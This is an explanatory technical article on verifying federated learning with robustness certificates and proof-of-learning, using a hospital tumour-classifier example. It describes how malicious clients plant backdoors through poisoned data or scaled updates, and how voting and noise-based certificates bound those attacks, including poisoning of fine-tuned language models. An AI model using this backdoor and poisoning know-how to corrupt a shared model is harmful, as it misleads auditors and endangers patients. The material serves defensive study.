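# Certified Robustness and Proof-of-Learning as Verification Tools for Federated Learning

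## Federated learning and what there is to verify

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties that are unwilling or not allowed to pool it. Each party (a *client*) trains the model on its own records and sends out only the resulting change to the model, its *update*. A central *server* combines the updates and sends the improved model back, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method's name and standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, since typed messages and photographs are good training data that few people want to upload. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) note in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* that Google has since deployed the method for next-word prediction on its phone keyboard. Hospitals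 are the other standard case, because the law often stops them from sharing patient records.

When one organisation trains a model on its own data, a sceptic with enough access can go back to the data and the code. A federated model is harder to check because nobody holds all the data or sees the whole computation. Researchers have proposed two kinds of evidence to help. A *robustness certificate* is a mathematical guarantee that a prediction stays the same under every attack within a stated limit, such as attacks by up to five dishonest clients. A *proof-of-learning* is a log of a training run that contains saved copies of the model's weights, the training settings and references to the data. A verifier checks the log by re-running some of the steps.

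Suppose that 100 hospitals, each with 1,000 labelled chest scans, train a classifier that marks a scan "tumour" or "clear". A company runs the server, and an outside auditor, who works for neither the company nor any hospital, has to judge the result. The auditor should test the classifier on fresh scans, but even a large number of tests can miss a *backdoor*, which is planted misbehaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a chosen pattern. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues' *SoK*, a 2026 survey of ways to verify federated learning, cites a theoretical result that an untrusted trainer can plant a backdoor so well that no efficient test distinguishes the model from an honestly trained one. For example, a classifier that calls every scan with a certain faint mark "clear" could pass every test the auditor tries. So the auditor also wants evidence about how the model was trained.

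### One round, step by step

A *round* is one cycle of the process. In the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, the server first picks some of the clients at random (with only 100 hospitals, it could simply pick all of them) and sends each one the current weights. Each client then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error on that batch, and repeats this for an agreed number of passes over its data. Each client sends back its final weights, and the server averages them, giving more influence to clients with more data.

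Write $w_t$ for the shared model's weights at the start of round $t$, $w^k_{t+1}$ for the weights client $k$ has after its local training, $n_k$ for its number of training examples, and $n$ for the total number across the clients taking part. The server computes

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}.$$

Call client $k$'s update $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$. The fractions $n_k/n$ add up to 1, so the same rule reads

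$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k.$$

The new model is the old model plus the weighted sum of the updates. If all 100 hospitals have equal amounts of data, each update is multiplied by 1/100, so a hospital whose training raises a parameter by 0.5 raises it in the shared model by 0.005.

McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers, each on its own 600 examples, and averaged their weights. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a lower error on the full training set than either recogniser. For this reason, every round of federated learning begins with all participants receiving the same model. An auditor can interpret a claim about a hospital's update only relative to the exact weights the hospital started from.

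In this formula, the server uses the $\Delta_k$ and $n_k$ that each client reports without checking either. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) lists lying about the amount or quality of one's data among the standard ways for a client to misbehave. A hospital that claims 99,000 scans instead of 1,000 gets as much weight as the other 99 hospitals together.

### What a malicious client can do

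A *malicious client* is one that may send any update or train on data it has altered. Corrupting the model in either way is *poisoning*. Some attackers only want to reduce the model's accuracy. Others want to plant a backdoor while keeping the model working well, since a model that fails visibly gets discarded.

A hospital that poisons through its data might add a small mark to a few hundred tumour scans, relabel them "clear", and then train exactly as agreed. A hospital that poisons through its update can skip the training and send whatever numbers it likes. Suppose it has privately built a backdoored model $w^*$ and wants the shared model to become $w^*$. Its fraction is 1/100, so it sends $100\,(w^* - w_t)$. Averaging divides this by 100, and the shared model becomes $w^*$ plus the other hospitals' averaged contributions, which are small late in training. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving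 Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) also cites a demonstration that a single malicious participant can mount a poisoning attack. According to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), an adversary with one client may be insignificant among a great many phones but have enormous impact among a few organisations.

Altering the update is a more general attack than altering the training data. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain why in *FLCert*. Training on poisoned data produces a set of local weights, which a malicious client can instead send directly as a tampered model. Anything the client could achieve by altering its data, it can therefore also achieve by altering its update. The reverse does not hold, because, as *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes, a hand-made update need not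 correspond to any ordinary training.

A defence that holds against arbitrary updates therefore also covers poisoned data. A check that forces every hospital to train as agreed prevents hand-made updates, but it does not stop the hospital with the relabelled scans, because that hospital did train as agreed.

Many certified defences from centralised training do not carry over to federated learning because they guarantee a prediction only against a limited number of poisoned examples. One malicious hospital with 1,000 scans can poison all of them, or claim scans that do not exist. It therefore makes more sense to count malicious clients than poisoned examples.

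### Secure aggregation, and what it hides

So far the server has received each hospital's update in the clear, and a submission a hundred times larger than the rest would stand out. But this access threatens privacy, because updates can leak the data behind them. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model whose input is a list of the words used. In that model, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient reveal exactly which words the user has typed.

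*Secure aggregation* is a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. A common way to build it uses random masks that cancel. Hospitals A and B agree on a random vector $r$ that the server does not know. A sends its update plus $r$, and B sends its update minus $r$. Either message alone looks like noise, and adding the two removes $r$. If every pair among the 100 hospitals does this, each submission carries 99 masks, and all 4,950 disappear from the total. (Working protocols need extra machinery for clients that drop out halfway, whose masks would otherwise stay in the sum.)

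The oversized update now looks like all the others, so if the total comes out strange, the server cannot tell which hospital caused it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists this among the limits of the leading protocols, which cannot enforce that inputs are well formed. *EIFFeL* (2021) describes a conflict between the clients, who want nobody to learn more about an update than the total reveals, and the server, which wants to know that each update passes some public test of validity.

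Cryptography can partly reconcile them. In several protocols, each client attaches a proof that its hidden update passes a test, usually a cap on the update's overall size. One hospital in 100 can then move the shared model by at most a hundredth of the cap in a round. *Armadillo* (2025), a secure aggregation protocol with such checks, cites backdoor experiments in which a cap at the 90th percentile of honest clients' update sizes almost neutralised attacks that rely on scaling up the malicious update. But a hospital can pass a size check with random numbers and no training, as Rizzini and colleagues point out. It can also pass with a small, carefully aimed poisoned update.

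Secure aggregation also does not stop the server from announcing a false total. In the usual design a single server announces the total, and *Distributed HDMM* (2025) notes that such protocols typically do not ensure a correct output if that server is corrupt, because it can announce any value. The model may therefore be wrong even though the hospitals' data stay private.

### Robust averaging rules

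If we set privacy aside again and let the server see individual updates, it can replace the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Suppose five hospitals propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 50 to a single weight. The average is 10.16, which is useless. The *median*, or middle value, is 0.2. The *trimmed mean* discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives about 0.23. Both rules treat each weight separately. *Krum* instead compares whole updates. It scores each update by its squared distance from the updates nearest to it, and the server adopts the one with the lowest score. With 100 hospitals, the server therefore discards 99 updates in every round.

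These rules stop the crude scaling attack, and theorems bound how far the final weights can drift from those the same clients would have produced if all had been honest. Gong's lecture slides, *Secure Federated Learning*, list the assumptions behind these bounds, including that the clients' data come from the same distribution and that the loss function is smooth. The assumption about the data is doubtful for hospitals, which treat different patients and use different scanners.

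Even if the assumptions hold, the bound covers only the weights, and the patient cares about the label. A simple classifier might multiply each of a scan's 10,000 pixels (valued between 0 and 1) by a weight, add up the results, and report a tumour if the total is above zero. Shifting every weight by 0.001, a barely noticeable change to each, can move the total by as much as 10. Whether that changes the label for a given scan depends on how far its total was from zero, which can't be determined from a bound on the weights. In a deep network, the layers compound the effect and make it much harder to trace.

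Cao and colleagues made this objection in 2021, and added that in practice attackers had already substantially lowered the accuracy of models trained under robust rules by tailoring their updates. A poisoned update can have plausible values in every coordinate and lie at a plausible distance from its neighbours, and still pull the model in the wrong direction round after round.

### Certified accuracy

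The auditor would like a guarantee on the label itself. Cao, Zhang and colleagues define the *certified security level* of an input as the largest number of malicious clients that provably cannot change the prediction for that input, whatever they do. The level varies by scan, so an easy scan might keep its label against any ten malicious hospitals, while a borderline one might have a level of zero.

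A model can be provably stable and still wrong, so the usual measure combines stability with correctness. *Certified accuracy* at $m$ malicious clients is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified security level is at least $m$.

Suppose the auditor brings 1,000 test scans and the classifier gets 920 right, 750 of which have a level of five or more. Certified accuracy at five is then 75%, so if no more than five hospitals are malicious, no poisoning attack can push accuracy on these scans below 75%. The other 170 correct answers may also be safe, but nobody has proved it. Certified accuracy never rises as $m$ increases. Cao and colleagues report 81% certified accuracy on MNIST, a standard and fairly easy set of handwritten digits, with 100 of 1,000 simulated clients malicious.

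The auditor has to supply $m$, because the calculation does not estimate how many hospitals are malicious. The percentage also applies only to the kind of input in the test set. To measure protection against backdoors, Cao and colleagues compute it on test images that carry the attacker's pattern. An auditor who does not know the pattern cannot assemble that test set, and a good score on ordinary scans does not show protection against backdoors.

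### Four claims an auditor may want

"Is this model sound?" bundles together several claims that can be true or false separately. Four of them matter most.

| Claim | How it could fail among the hospitals | Robustness certificate | Proof-of-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction:** a few clients did not sway the predictions | Five hospitals plant a backdoor together | Addresses it, up to a stated number of clients | Does not address it |
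| **Training:** each client trained as agreed | A hospital sends invented numbers | Does not address it | Addresses it, within a tolerance for hardware noise |
| **Aggregation:** the server combined the updates correctly | The company drops ten hospitals' updates | Does not address it | Does not address it |
| **Data:** the data were what the clients said they were | A hospital relabels its tumour scans | Does not address it | Does not address it |

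Rizzini and colleagues cut the claims about process more finely, into seven, but these four are enough to show what each tool leaves open.

The prediction claim depends on the aggregation claim but not on the training claim. A certificate for five malicious clients holds whatever those five send, so it makes no difference whether they trained. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) observes that robust rules all assume that somebody runs them honestly. The same is true of certificates. If the company computes a certificate for one model and ships another, the guarantee does not apply to the model people use. The paper's protocol has the server prove that it excluded outliers by the published rule and correctly combined the remaining updates. This required giving up secure aggregation, so the server receives every update in the clear.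 The protocol also avoids the median and Krum, which rely on sorting and similar operations that take a lot of computation to prove at the scale of a whole model.

The count of malicious clients is meaningful only if one attacker cannot enrol under many names. This is less of a concern with 100 licensed hospitals than with phones.

Proving the training claim does not establish the prediction claim. The hospital that relabelled its tumour scans and then followed the training procedure would have a valid proof-of-learning for every round, but the model would still contain the backdoor. Rizzini and colleagues reach the same conclusion about stronger, cryptographic proofs, because a client can still poison the model by training correctly on maliciously chosen examples, even if it registered those examples beforehand.

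The last of the four claims, about the data, is the hardest to verify. Zhang and Yu describe a scheme in which each client regularly computes a cryptographic fingerprint of its records and stores it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. In a dispute, the server can check whether the records have changed since. The check does not establish that a scan labelled "clear" was clear when the hospital registered it. A radiologist would have to look at the scans to find that out, and the hospitals chose federated learning to keep outsiders from seeing them.

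## Robustness certificates from voting among separately trained models

In ordinary federated learning, every client's update goes into one shared model, so a single malicious client can affect every prediction. In 2021 Cao and colleagues proposed *ensemble federated learning* to limit this influence. The server forms many groups of clients and trains a separate model on each group, and the models then classify an input by voting. A malicious client can corrupt only the models it helped to train. Cao and colleagues described this as the first federated learning method with a provable guarantee against malicious clients.

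In 2022 Cao and colleagues extended the idea into FLCert, which forms the groups in one of two ways. The *deterministic variant* puts every client in exactly one group. The *random variant*, the 2021 method, draws each group at random from all the clients, so one client may be in several groups and another in none.

### Counting the votes an attacker can change

Suppose the server splits the 100 hospitals into 20 groups of five. Each group uses federated learning among its members to train its own tumour classifier. All 20 classifiers label each new scan, and the label with the most votes wins. Say 16 vote "tumour" and four vote "clear".

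The certificate assumes the worst case, in which one malicious hospital fully controls its group's classifier. That hospital can change a "tumour" vote to "clear", which narrows the gap by two. Five malicious hospitals in five different groups can bring the count to 11 against 9, so the label stays "tumour". A sixth in another group could make it 10 against 10, and the label would then depend on the rule for ties.

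For the general formula, let $n_y$ be the number of votes for the winning label $y$, and $n_z$ the number for the runner-up $z$. Each client belongs to one group, so $m$ malicious clients can change at most $m$ votes. After the worst possible attack, $y$ has $n_y - m$ votes and $z$ has $n_z + m$. FLCert breaks ties in favour of the label with the lower class index, meaning the one that comes earlier in the list of labels. So $y$ still wins if $n_y - m$ is larger than $n_z + m$, or if the two are equal and $y$ has the lower index. Solving for $m$ gives the certified security level:

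$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up has the lower class index and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 500 groups vote, with 380 votes for the winner, 90 for the runner-up, and 30 for other classes, and the runner-up has a lower class index than the winner. Half of $380 - 90 - 1$ is 144.5, which rounds down to a certified level of 144. With 144 malicious clients, the count could shift to 236 against 234 and the label would stay the same, but with 145 it could become a 235–235 tie, which the runner-up would win because of its lower index.

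The formula requires two precautions in training. The server assigns clients to groups by hashing their user IDs, which makes the assignment effectively random. Clients cannot change their IDs after registration, so nothing a client does in training changes which group it or any other client belongs to. The server also fixes the seeds of the random number generators, because the proof compares the real training run with an imaginary one in which every client was honest, and a group without malicious clients has to produce exactly the same model in both.

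An auditor sees only the models from the real run, some of which attackers may already have poisoned. The argument still applies, because going from the poisoned run to the honest one also changes at most $m$ votes. If the delivered classifiers vote 16 to 4 for "tumour", an honest run would have given the same label unless more than five hospitals were malicious. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) makes the same point about voting certificates in general, which do not require clean training data. The certificates still assume that the server is honest and that clients cannot enrol twice.

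### Drawing the groups at random

In the random variant, each group consists of $k$ clients drawn from all $n$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible groups. Let $p_y$ be the share of all these groups whose models would vote for $y$, and $p_z$ the share for the runner-up. If $m$ clients are malicious, the share of groups that contain none of them is $\binom{n-m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. All the other groups could switch from $y$ to $z$ in the worst case, so $y$ is sure to win as long as

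$$p_y - p_z > 2 - 2\,\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The certified security level is the largest $m$ that satisfies this.

With 1,000 clients, groups of two and 100 malicious clients, about 19% of all possible pairs include a malicious client, slightly less than 20% because some pairs contain two. The vote gap in the random variant therefore has to exceed 0.38. The deterministic variant, with 500 groups, has to allow for the 100 malicious clients being in 100 different groups, which is 20% of the votes, so it needs a gap of 0.40. The random variant's advantage grows with the number of malicious clients. A unanimous vote protects against 292 malicious clients in the random variant and 249 or 250 in the deterministic one, depending on the tie-break.

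The server has to find $p_y$ and $p_z$. With 30 clients and groups of two, there are only 435 possible groups, so it can train a model on every one. With 100 hospitals and groups of ten, there are about 17 trillion, so it has to train models on a sample of $N$ groups and estimate the shares from their votes.

### What estimation costs

Suppose 380 of 500 sampled models vote for $y$. The true share is probably near 0.76, but it could be lower, and a certificate based on an overestimate could be false. Cao and colleagues therefore use the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to find a lower bound on a true share from a count. If $N_y$ of the $N$ models vote for $y$ and there are $d$ test inputs, the bound is

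$$\underline{p_y} = \mathcal{B}\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{d};\, N_y,\, N - N_y + 1\right),$$

where $\mathcal{B}(q; v, w)$ is the $q$-th quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $v$ and $w$. The number $\alpha$ is the error they allow for the whole test set, which they set to 0.001. Because they divide it among the test inputs, the chance that even one certificate in the set is wrong is at most one in 1,000. With 10,000 test images, each separate bound may fail with a probability of only one in ten million.

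The algorithm uses $1 - \underline{p_y}$ as the upper bound for the runner-up, which treats every vote not secured for $y$ as a vote for a single class. If the lower bound for $y$ does not exceed this upper bound, the algorithm abstains on that input.

These precautions substantially reduce the certified security level. If the shares in the example above were exactly 0.76 and 0.18, the random variant would certify robustness against 157 malicious clients, compared with 144 for the deterministic variant. With 10,000 test images, the bound lowers the winner's share to about 0.65 and raises the rival's to about 0.35, and the certified security level drops below 80.

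In the FLCert experiments, the random variant with few groups could not certify any input against even one malicious client on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, with 20 groups) or on HAR (motion data from the smartphones of 30 people, with 15 groups). Cao and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate estimates of the vote shares. A quick calculation for 20 models and 10,000 test images gives a lower bound of only about 0.45 on the winning label's vote share, even after a unanimous vote, so the algorithm has to abstain on every image. When 500 models were trained on random pairs of clients in HAR, certified accuracy stayed above zero with up to 8 of the 30 clients malicious, but each person's phone then has to help train about 33 models instead of one.

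### Why the bound cannot be improved for free

Cao and colleagues also prove that the level for the random variant is *tight*. For any larger number of malicious clients, some training algorithm fits the known vote shares but gives a different label or a tie. Proving a higher level therefore requires an assumption about how the groups train.

The same holds for the deterministic variant. Suppose 145 malicious clients sit in 145 different groups that would otherwise have voted for $y$, and the training algorithm lets a single client determine its group's model. These clients then win the vote in the example of 380 against 90, and the vote counts do not rule this out.

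Although the certificate is tight, it can understate a system's actual robustness. If groups of five hospitals combine their updates with the median, one malicious hospital may well fail to control its group's classifier, but the certificate is computed as if it succeeds. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because their derivation uses no knowledge of the task or the training algorithm. Raising the certified level requires using such knowledge or widening the vote gap.

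### What the experiments found

The earlier figure of 81% certified accuracy on MNIST comes from the deterministic variant with 500 groups and the digits spread evenly over the 1,000 clients. Real clients rarely have such similar data, so Cao and colleagues also tested an uneven split. They divided the clients into ten sets, one for each digit, and sent each training image to the set for its digit with probability 0.5. The best certified accuracy on this split with 100 malicious clients was 74%.

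A single model trained by plain averaging did better than the voting models when every client was honest. With one malicious client, the averaged model's certified accuracy was zero on all five datasets, because one client can replace an averaged model. A certificate based on clipping and noise also scored zero in this test, because it assumes a limit on how much a client changes its data.

Voting need not require more work from clients than ordinary training. In ordinary training, the server ran 1,000 rounds and picked a tenth of the clients for each, so a client took part in about 100 rounds. With voting, each client belonged to one group of about two clients and took part in every round of its group. After 100 rounds, the deterministic variant had a certified accuracy of 0.73 on the uneven split, close to the 0.74 it reached with unlimited rounds. A small group's model converges faster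 because it fits the data of only a few clients.

Cao and colleagues also ran actual attacks. They used 200 groups of about five clients each, because Krum, the median and the trimmed mean make no sense for two clients. With few attackers, a single model was generally as good as the voting models or better, but the voting models did better than the single model as the number of attackers grew. The exception was FLTrust, a rule in which the server judges updates using its own small clean dataset. Under this rule, both the single model and the voting models withstood the attacks.

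Certified accuracy on images with a backdoor pattern was about the same as on normal images. The patterns were small, and a clean model's label for an image does not depend on them. This is mildly reassuring for an auditor who does not know the attacker's pattern, but a larger or more carefully designed pattern could give a different result.

### More groups or better models

With more groups, attackers have to corrupt more votes, but each model learns from fewer clients and is less accurate. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each of the 1,000 clients holds 60, and each of the 500 models learns from about 120. That is enough for a passable digit recogniser but would not be enough for most tasks.

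The table shows the choice for the 100 hospitals, each with 1,000 scans, in the deterministic variant. The last column gives the certified security level of a unanimous vote when the tie-break goes against the winner, which is the highest level the method can certify.

| Hospitals per group | Groups | Scans behind each classifier | Malicious hospitals a unanimous vote survives |
|---|---|---|---|
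| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 49 |
| 2 | 50 | 2,000 | 24 |
| 5 | 20 | 5,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 100,000 | 0 |

If each group has only one hospital, the hospitals train alone and there is no federated learning. With groups of ten hospitals, five malicious ones can be enough to defeat even a unanimous vote.

The random variant has a similar limit. In the 2021 experiments, Cao and colleagues trained 500 models, each on a random group of ten clients, and reached 88% certified accuracy on MNIST with 20 of 1,000 clients malicious. Certified accuracy fell to zero at 61 malicious clients (6.1%). Better models would not have helped, because at that point the condition fails even if all 500 models agree. On HAR, with one model for each of the 435 pairs of clients, certified accuracy fell to zero at 9 malicious clients out of 30, where more than half of the pairs include a malicious client.

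In 2021 they also varied the number of sampled models. Increasing it from 100 to 500 raised certified accuracy a lot, but increasing it further to 1,000 added little. When they made the data very uneven by giving 90% of each digit's images to one tenth of the clients, certified accuracy dropped but was still 83% with ten malicious clients.

Someone also has to store every model and query all of them for each prediction. Cao and colleagues argue that this is practical because 500 models are enough, the server can compress them, and they can run in parallel. This is clearly true for digit recognisers, and a hospital could run twenty tumour classifiers without much difficulty. But Google's federated keyboard model runs on phones, and a phone probably couldn't run 500 language models each time it suggests a word.

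### Clients with very different data

The vote gap shrinks when clients hold very different kinds of data, because a random group may lack some kinds. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, studied an extreme case with 100 simulated clients that each held only two of the ten digits. FLCert's certified accuracy depended heavily on how clients were randomly grouped, with a standard deviation of around ten percentage points over ten runs with four malicious clients.

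Their remedy is to put clients with different data in the same group. Each client first trains for one pass over its data and sends the server its update. Clients with the same digits produce similar updates, so the server can sort the clients into clusters without seeing their data. It then forms each group by taking one client from each cluster. In the experiment, this gave 20 groups of five, each of which covered all ten digits. The groups then train and vote much as in FLCert.

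With 50 training images per client, certified accuracy on MNIST stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients, compared with two for FLCert. It stayed above 60% with up to nine, compared with three for FLCert. Nine is the most that 20 groups can tolerate unless the tie-break helps. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the method also tolerated about twice as many malicious clients as FLCert. Nakada and colleagues also tried the opposite, grouping similar clients together. That approach reached only 26.7% on MNIST even without attackers, because no model learned to tell one client type's digits from another's.

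The method behind these gains weakens the proof. FLCert's guarantee requires that a group without malicious clients has the same members with or without an attack, and hashing the client IDs ensures this. CARVY-FL instead forms groups based on clients' updates, which malicious clients can fabricate. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may influence which cluster it joins, but note that certified accuracy already allows for any placement of the attackers. However, an attacker that moves to another cluster can also change the groups of honest clients that the server assigns after it. One malicious client might then change the membership of many groups, which the vote formula does not allow for. The certified figures therefore hold only if attackers behave honestly until the server has formed the groups.

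The server also has to see each client's first update, which rules out secure aggregation at that stage. FLCert with plain averaging avoids this problem because the server never needs to see individual updates, but a sum over two clients hides each client's update much less well than a sum over 1,000.

CARVY-FL, from August 2026, is the most recent of these federated methods. Its tests used 100 simulated clients and small greyscale images. The largest federated test of voting certificates is still FLCert's, which included 80,000 Reddit users and a next-word predictor.

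### Voting on actions and on text

In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) extended the voting method to agents that learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation. They group the agents by hashed ID and train one decision-making policy per group. If the possible actions form a short list, such as "left" and "right", the policies choose by majority vote, with the same guarantee as for labels.

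If the action is a number, such as how hard to push, the policies will rarely agree exactly, so the system takes the geometric median of their proposals, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The guarantee is weaker in this case because an attack can change the action, but only by a bounded amount as long as there are fewer than half as many malicious agents as groups. In three simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, the method with robust rules inside the groups earned nearly as much reward under attack as plain averaging earned without one.

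Generated text is harder to certify because a language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If an attacker changes the third token, the certificate for the fourth no longer holds, because it applies only when the first three are unchanged. The number of possible answers is also very large, and most differences between them are harmless.

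Ghitu and Wicker deal with this by separating two guarantees. *Stability* means that an attacker cannot change the text at all. *Validity* means that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful text, and it is often much easier to certify. Suppose 20 models vote on the next token, 12 for one token and eight for another. An attacker can change the outright winner by switching three votes. Making a third token with no votes win outright takes eight switched votes, because that token has to overtake both of the others. Their algorithm calculates how many votes an attacker would have to switch to make any given token win. For longer texts, the models can vote on each token in turn, which gives the strongest guarantee, or on whole phrases, which is faster but splits the vote among many slightly different wordings.

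In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of an AI assistant calling software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small language model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have had to alter at least 249 examples to make the assistant call a different valid tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, against 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But when a single graphics processor ran the 500 models one after another, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answering about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of examples an attacker would have to alter fell to 163.

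Guarantees for free-form text were much shorter. With 20 models fine-tuned on human preferences between answers, plain voting certified on average about the first six tokens against one altered training example, but at most half a token against nine. The validity guarantees were stronger. Against nine altered examples, an attacker provably could not force the first eight or nine tokens of a given harmful answer, on average. In practice the ensemble resisted far more poisoning than any certificate covered. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned a tenth of the preference data, the attack's success rate in one of the worst cases fell from 48.9% with a single model to 5.7% with the ensemble.

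These results concern altered examples in one central dataset. To protect against malicious clients, a developer could train each model on a group of clients instead of a slice of the data. The vote arithmetic would be the same but would count clients instead of examples, though Ghitu and Wicker do not test this. Their certificates also cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pre-trained model, so a backdoor in that model could persist in all of them and win the vote unanimously. The same could happen if 20 groups of hospitals all started from one downloaded image model.

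## Robustness certificates from clipping and noise

When separately trained models vote, each model learns from only a few clients. Another kind of certificate lets all the clients train one model together, then takes a vote among many copies of the finished model, each with different random noise added. The main federated example is *CRFL* (Certifiably Robust Federated Learning; Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021). It needs only one training run, but its guarantee covers a much narrower range of attacks than voting among separate models does.

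### Randomized smoothing

CRFL builds on *randomized smoothing*, which researchers first developed to protect classifiers against slightly altered inputs. To smooth a tumour classifier's prediction for a scan, one makes 1,000 copies of the scan, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies the copies, and returns the most common label.

Suppose someone alters the original scan slightly. This shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so most of the noisy copies could have come from either scan. With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each pixel and a shift of length $0.1\sigma$, the share of copies that any classifier gives a particular label can change by at most about four percentage points. If the classifier labelled 70% of the copies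 "tumour" and 10% "clear" before the alteration, it will label at least 66% "tumour" and at most 14% "clear" afterwards.

The *length* of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. Turning one pixel from black (0) to white (1) is a change of length 1, and turning four black pixels white is a change of length 2. No change shorter than the *certified radius* can alter the label, and this radius grows with the winning label's margin.

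A finite number of noisy copies gives only an estimate of the vote shares, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty, as in FLCert's random variant. Rosenfeld (2020) makes this point in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* and adds that a certified label can still be wrong.

The argument works for noise on anything that affects a prediction, including the training data. Rosenfeld and his co-authors treated training and prediction as a single function of the training set and the test input, and added noise to the training labels. On handwritten 1s and 7s, an ordinary neural network did worse than random guessing once an attacker had flipped 4% of the training labels, while the smoothed classifier kept a certified accuracy of 75%.

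Every vote then needs its own training run, so Rosenfeld and his co-authors used a simple linear classifier that they could refit with almost no compute. In federated learning, the clients would also have to add the noise to their own data, and a malicious client could skip that step. Xie and colleagues instead add the noise to the model's weights, which the server can do by itself.

### How CRFL trains and votes

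In each round, the clients train on their own data and the server averages their updates as usual. The server then *clips* the new model by scaling its full weight vector down to a Euclidean norm of $\rho_t$ if the norm exceeds that threshold. Next, it adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to every weight and sends the noisy model out for the next round. In the last round, it clips the model but adds no noise.

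CRFL clips the combined model and doesn't limit what a single client sends, whereas some secure aggregation protocols cap each client's update. Because the server needs only the sum of the updates, it could run CRFL under secure aggregation, which is difficult with rules like Krum and the median.

To make predictions, the server creates 1,000 copies of the final model and adds fresh noise to the weights of each. It can reuse these copies for every scan. For each scan, the server calculates the share of copies that predict each class, then subtracts a safety margin from the largest share and adds the same margin to the second largest. With 1,000 copies and an error rate of 0.001, the margin is about 0.059. If the first adjusted share is no longer larger than the second, the server abstains.

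### The certified radius

The certificate covers one particular attack. A number of malicious clients, $m$, behave honestly until round $s$. In that round, each of them trains on batches in which some examples carry a backdoor, multiplies its update by a scaling factor, and sends it. From the next round on they are honest again. Write $\|\delta\|$ for the length of the change that the backdoor makes to an example. The label provably stays the same as long as $\|\delta\|$ is below the radius

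$$r = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)\,\sigma_s^2}{2\,m\,L^2\,\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(a_i\,\gamma_i\,\tau_i\,\eta_i\,b_i\right)^2\,\prod_{t=s+1}^{T}\left(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t)-1\right)}}$$

where $T$ is the last round and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $x$. The table explains the other quantities and gives their values in the MNIST experiment, which had 20 clients.

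| Symbol | Meaning | MNIST value | Does the server know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_A$, $p_B$ | Vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, after the safety margin | Varies by input | Yes |
| $\sigma_t$ | Noise in round $t$ | 0.01 | Yes |
| $\rho_t$ | Clipping threshold in round $t$ | $0.1t + 2$ | Yes |
| $L$ | Limit on how fast an example's gradient changes as the example changes | 4.1 | Only for simple models |
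| $a_i$ | Client $i$'s weight in the average | 1/20 | Yes |
| $\tau_i$, $\eta_i$ | Client $i$'s number of local training steps and its learning rate | 30 and 0.001 | It prescribes them but cannot enforce them |
| $m$ | Number of malicious clients | 1 | No |
| $s$ | Attack round | 10 | No |
| $b_i$ | Share of backdoored examples in each batch | 5% | No |
| $\gamma_i$ | Scaling factor | 10 | No |

If the adjusted vote shares for a digit are 0.7 and 0.1, the radius with the MNIST values is about 1.29. The certificate then covers an attacker who turns one pixel of each poisoned image from black to white, but not two. A unanimous vote raises the radius only to 1.99, just too small to cover a pattern of four white pixels, which has length 2. The backdoor in the experiments was much fainter, with a length of 0.1.

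### Why the certificate holds

The proof first bounds the distance between the poisoned model and the model a clean run would have produced. It then shows that two models within that distance give the same label.

In the attack round, the poisoned and clean runs start from the same weights. A backdoor of length $\|\delta\|$ changes an example's gradient by at most $L\|\delta\|$, so a batch with a share $b$ of backdoored examples has a gradient off by at most $bL\|\delta\|$. Xie and colleagues show that each local step adds at most $2\eta bL\|\delta\|$ to the gap between the poisoned and the clean local model. After $\tau$ steps, scaling and averaging, one malicious client has moved the shared model by at most $2a\gamma\tau\eta bL\|\delta\|$. In the MNIST experiment, this bound is about 0.0006 for a pattern of length 0.1.

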